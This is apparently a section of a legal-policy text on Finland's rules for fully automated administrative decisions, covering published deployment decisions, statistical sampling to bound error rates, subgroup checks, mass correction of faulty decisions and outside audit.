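The agency must also take technical steps, based on a risk assessment, to keep its data correct and up to date. It then makes a formal deployment decision, which it must publish on its website. The decision gives the legal grounds, lists the underlying documents, and names the decision-maker and a contact point. A later change requires a new decision if it reopens the question of whether the law allows automation. Replacing an official's step with an automated one would surely require a new decision. Raising the income limit in line with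 inflation presumably would not, although a typing error in the new limit could affect every claimant.

Once the program is running, the agency must monitor whether its decisions are correct, act without delay on any fault that could affect the outcome, and record the fault and its effects. For at least five years after each decision, it must be able to show which rules the computer applied and where a human took part. Unlike Canada's directive, the chapter does not vary these duties according to how much is at stake.

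One named person is responsible for testing the procedure and one for monitoring it and handling faults, though the law does not require them to be different people. Mäntylä and colleagues explain why Finland requires named people. The immigration service had proposed making only its head liable for automated decisions, which the Constitutional Law Committee dismissed as formal and artificial. The deputy ombudsman had similar doubts about the tax office, which held only its "process owners" liable. A director-general cannot know how each program counts days, so making only that person liable does little to prevent mistakes. Written duties also protect staff, who should not face prosecution over a task nobody gave them.

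The chapter covers only procedures in which a computer makes the final decision. Parliament's Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) explained in *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp* that these procedures needed legislation urgently, while legislation on automation in investigating a case or hearing the person could wait. A Finnish agency could therefore use a model like the Dutch childcare benefit one to advise its officials without meeting any of the chapter's requirements.

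### Two published decisions

In October 2024 the KEHA Centre, which runs online services with Finland's employment authorities, adopted an automated procedure for the statements those authorities issue when someone starts or stops looking for work. The benefits agency Kela or an unemployment fund relies on this statement when deciding whether to pay. The deployment decision, KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), addresses each legal condition and names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it. The program may send a case to an official if, for example, the jobseeker's information contradicts other data.

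A jobseeker can learn from this decision that a computer may handle the case and why the agency considers that lawful, but not what would lead to an unfavourable statement. The processing rules are in a separate document that the decision only lists. The KEHA Centre explains that some outcomes follow directly from the law and others from settled practice, without saying which. It also says that it has tested the procedure and planned its quality control, but it gives no sample size or error rate. Traficom, the transport agency, likewise says that it assesses and approves quality and monitoring before each deployment decision. People outside an agency cannot judge such assurances without seeing results.

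*Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotto tapaturmavakuutuksen laiminlyöntiasioissa*, a decision the State Treasury (Valtiokonttori) made in November 2024, concerns penalties for employers who fail to take out the required accident insurance for their workers. The Treasury issues 3,000 to 4,000 of these penalties a year, mostly at the minimum amount. It first writes to the person or company concerned. An official takes over the case if they reply in writing; otherwise, the computer may impose the penalty. It had been doing this since October 2018, six years before the Treasury published its reasons.

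One of those reasons is that handling such cases individually is neither appropriate nor possible. At 15 minutes each, however, 3,500 cases would take 875 hours, or just over half of one official's working year. Publication lets outsiders make this calculation, but the program can run without any outsider approving the Treasury's reasoning.

Agencies also differ in how finely they divide their decisions. The Legal Register Centre makes a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, according to Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making*. Finnish Customs has separate decisions for imports, exports and transit, among others. It supplies superseded versions on request, so an importer disputing a two-year-old declaration can ask for the version that applied at the time.

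### What a clean sample proves

An agency can monitor a running program by having officials rework a random sample of its decisions. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to 5 per cent at p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the sample contains no errors, the agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

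| Clean cases | Error rate is below | Wrong decisions possible among 5 million | Staff time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150,000 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50,000 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 750 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 | 7,500 hours |

If Finland's tax office checked 3,000 of its roughly 5 million automated income tax decisions on individuals and found nothing wrong, as many as 5,000 people could still have received a wrong decision. But the check would take one official only about half a year. The German quota of 2 per cent would mean 100,000 checks, far more than the 3,000 in this example, though the quota also serves to deter cheating.

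If the officials find one error among the 3,000, the upper limit rises to about 0.16 per cent, or roughly 8,000 people. The limit also depends on officials recognising errors. If they notice only 40 per cent of wrong decisions, 3,000 cases with no detected errors rule out only a rate above 0.25 per cent, or 12,500 people. Officials should therefore decide each case from the original evidence before they see the computer's result. They should also check it against the statute, rather than against internal policy alone as in Australia's jobseeker scheme.

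Sampling can also be slow to detect faults. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a week and checks 60 of them. If a new fault affects 1 per cent of decisions, the agency has a 45 per cent chance of finding it in the first week. It needs five weeks to reach a 95 per cent chance, and by then 5,000 people have received wrong decisions. If the fault affects 0.1 per cent of decisions, reaching a 95 per cent chance takes almost a year.

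Simple counts can provide an earlier warning of a problem. If a program normally stops 400 benefits a week and is about to stop 900, somebody should find out why before the letters go out.

### Small groups need their own samples

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, of which 5,000 concern people who have just changed jobs. The program misreads final pay from the old employer and so gets 10 per cent of those 5,000 wrong, but it makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is then 0.05 per cent. A general sample of 3,000 decisions would include about 15 job changers and would have a 22 per cent chance of containing none of the 500 wrong decisions. If it contained one or two, the program would still appear very accurate.

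If the agency instead drew 300 cases from the job changers alone, it would find about 30 errors. It should draw separate samples for groups whose data are often irregular, people who rarely complain, and those who would suffer most from a mistake. Chapter 6a requires an agency to document how it meant to avoid discrimination, but an agency that does only this still doesn't know whether it succeeded. Comparing groups is the obvious way to find out, though this can be difficult because an agency may not know its claimants' ethnic origin and may not be allowed to record it.

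Some groups are too small for random sampling to cover reliably. In its decision, the State Treasury recognizes that a child might owe the penalty, perhaps after inheriting a small business, but reasons that age makes no difference to the penalty and that the guardians will have a chance to respond. Such a child might appear once in several years, so random checks would almost certainly miss the case. Sending every such case to an official would cost almost nothing.

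### Correcting every affected case

Under chapter 6a, an agency that discovers a fault must record its effects, but the chapter leaves the correction of existing decisions to other legislation. The general Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority refuse to correct even a decision based on clearly wrong evidence. Chapter 6a alone would not stop an agency from repairing its program, recording that 5,000 people had received wrong decisions, and waiting for them to complain. If only 1 per cent complained, as with Finnish late fees, 50 people would get their money back.

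A legislature that exempts decisions from review should require the agency to correct all 5,000 cases without waiting for requests. The agency has the list, but the people on it cannot know that they share a problem, and many will have missed their deadline. If automation is meant to treat like cases alike, everyone affected by the same error should get the same correction.

The agency would first switch off the faulty rule and suspend any debt collection that depends on it. It would then use its records to list every case the rule decided, run those cases again under the corrected rule, and pay what it owes. If the program had miscounted the days in late-fee cases, the computer could do nearly all of this. If the program had wrongly treated flatmates as couples, the agency would lack the facts it needs, so it should restore the payments and ask each claimant for them. Where the fault led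 to overpayments, an official should review each case before the agency demands repayment.

Other agencies may have acted on a wrong decision before it is corrected. If the KEHA Centre found a fault in its statements, it would have to correct them and alert Kela and the unemployment funds, which would need to reopen their own decisions before anyone received a missing benefit.

If an agency keeps its records for only the five years the law requires, and nobody notices a fault for eight years, the records from the first three will be gone.

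### What auditors, ombudsmen and courts need to see

Under Chapter 6a, agencies mostly check themselves. The chapter does not require an outside audit or require agencies to publish the results of their samples, so an outsider who wants to test a system has to get evidence some other way.

Courts usually start from a single case. For example, nobody can appeal against the KEHA Centre's decision to deploy a system, so a jobseeker has to contest the resulting benefit decision. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, insist on separating the legality of a system from the legality of the decisions made with its help. Unlawful decisions may suggest that the system is unlawful, but such a system can still get some decisions right. Robodebt's formula gave the right answer for anyone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so a court hearing that person's appeal might have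 had no objection to the sum. A court can also annul one debt without making the agency change its rule for anyone else, as Australian tribunals repeatedly found.

An ombudsman can start from a complaint and then question the whole procedure. The Finnish deputy ombudsman did this with the tax office, but only 14 years after the office began automating. Auditors can act sooner because they do not need a complaint. They can also draw their own sample of cases, which an agency with a reputation to protect may be slow to do.

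To assess a system, any of these outsiders would need the rules in force on the relevant date and the data behind each decision. They should also be able to run invented cases through the program to see what it decides. Galetta and Hofmann argue that detailed reasons, especially about the data used, are a condition for any human review and the basis for regular monitoring. If the file gives only "income above the limit" as the reason, an auditor can check the decision little better than the claimant can.

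Auditors should also ask for sample results broken down by group and for the record of faults that chapter 6a requires. An agency that makes 16 million decisions a year and has recorded no faults probably isn't checking for them thoroughly.

### Whether these checks can replace a look at each case

Supporters of exemptions may claim that such controls protect people as well as an official's review of every decision would. Against errors in the rules, the controls protect people better. If a program adds 6 euros to every late fee, an official who sees a fee of 111 euros has no reason to suspect an error. Anyone who recalculates a few fees from the statute will notice at once, because all of them are wrong. Checking many refusals together can also reveal discrimination that may not be visible in any one of them.

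The claim fails for the woman whose back pay looks like current wages. An official who recalculates her case from the same register entry will mark it as correct and count it among the 3,000 cases without errors. The sampling limit therefore covers only errors visible in the file. To find the others, the agency would have to telephone some of the people in its sample and ask whether the facts are right. If it reached 300 and found no mistakes, it could put the rate of all errors below 1 per cent. Even then, she would have a 0.06 per cent chance of being among the 3,000 people drawn from 5 million, and the call might come long after her payments had stopped.

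A short check of her file would probably not have helped her either, so she loses very little if a well-designed sample replaces it. She needs a chance to explain before the decision, and someone to read her explanation. The State Treasury's letter offers this to anyone who replies. When people don't reply, the Treasury cannot tell whether they accept the penalty, are ill or never opened the letter. It could telephone 30 of them. If none had an explanation that an official should have considered, the Treasury could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of all non-repliers did.
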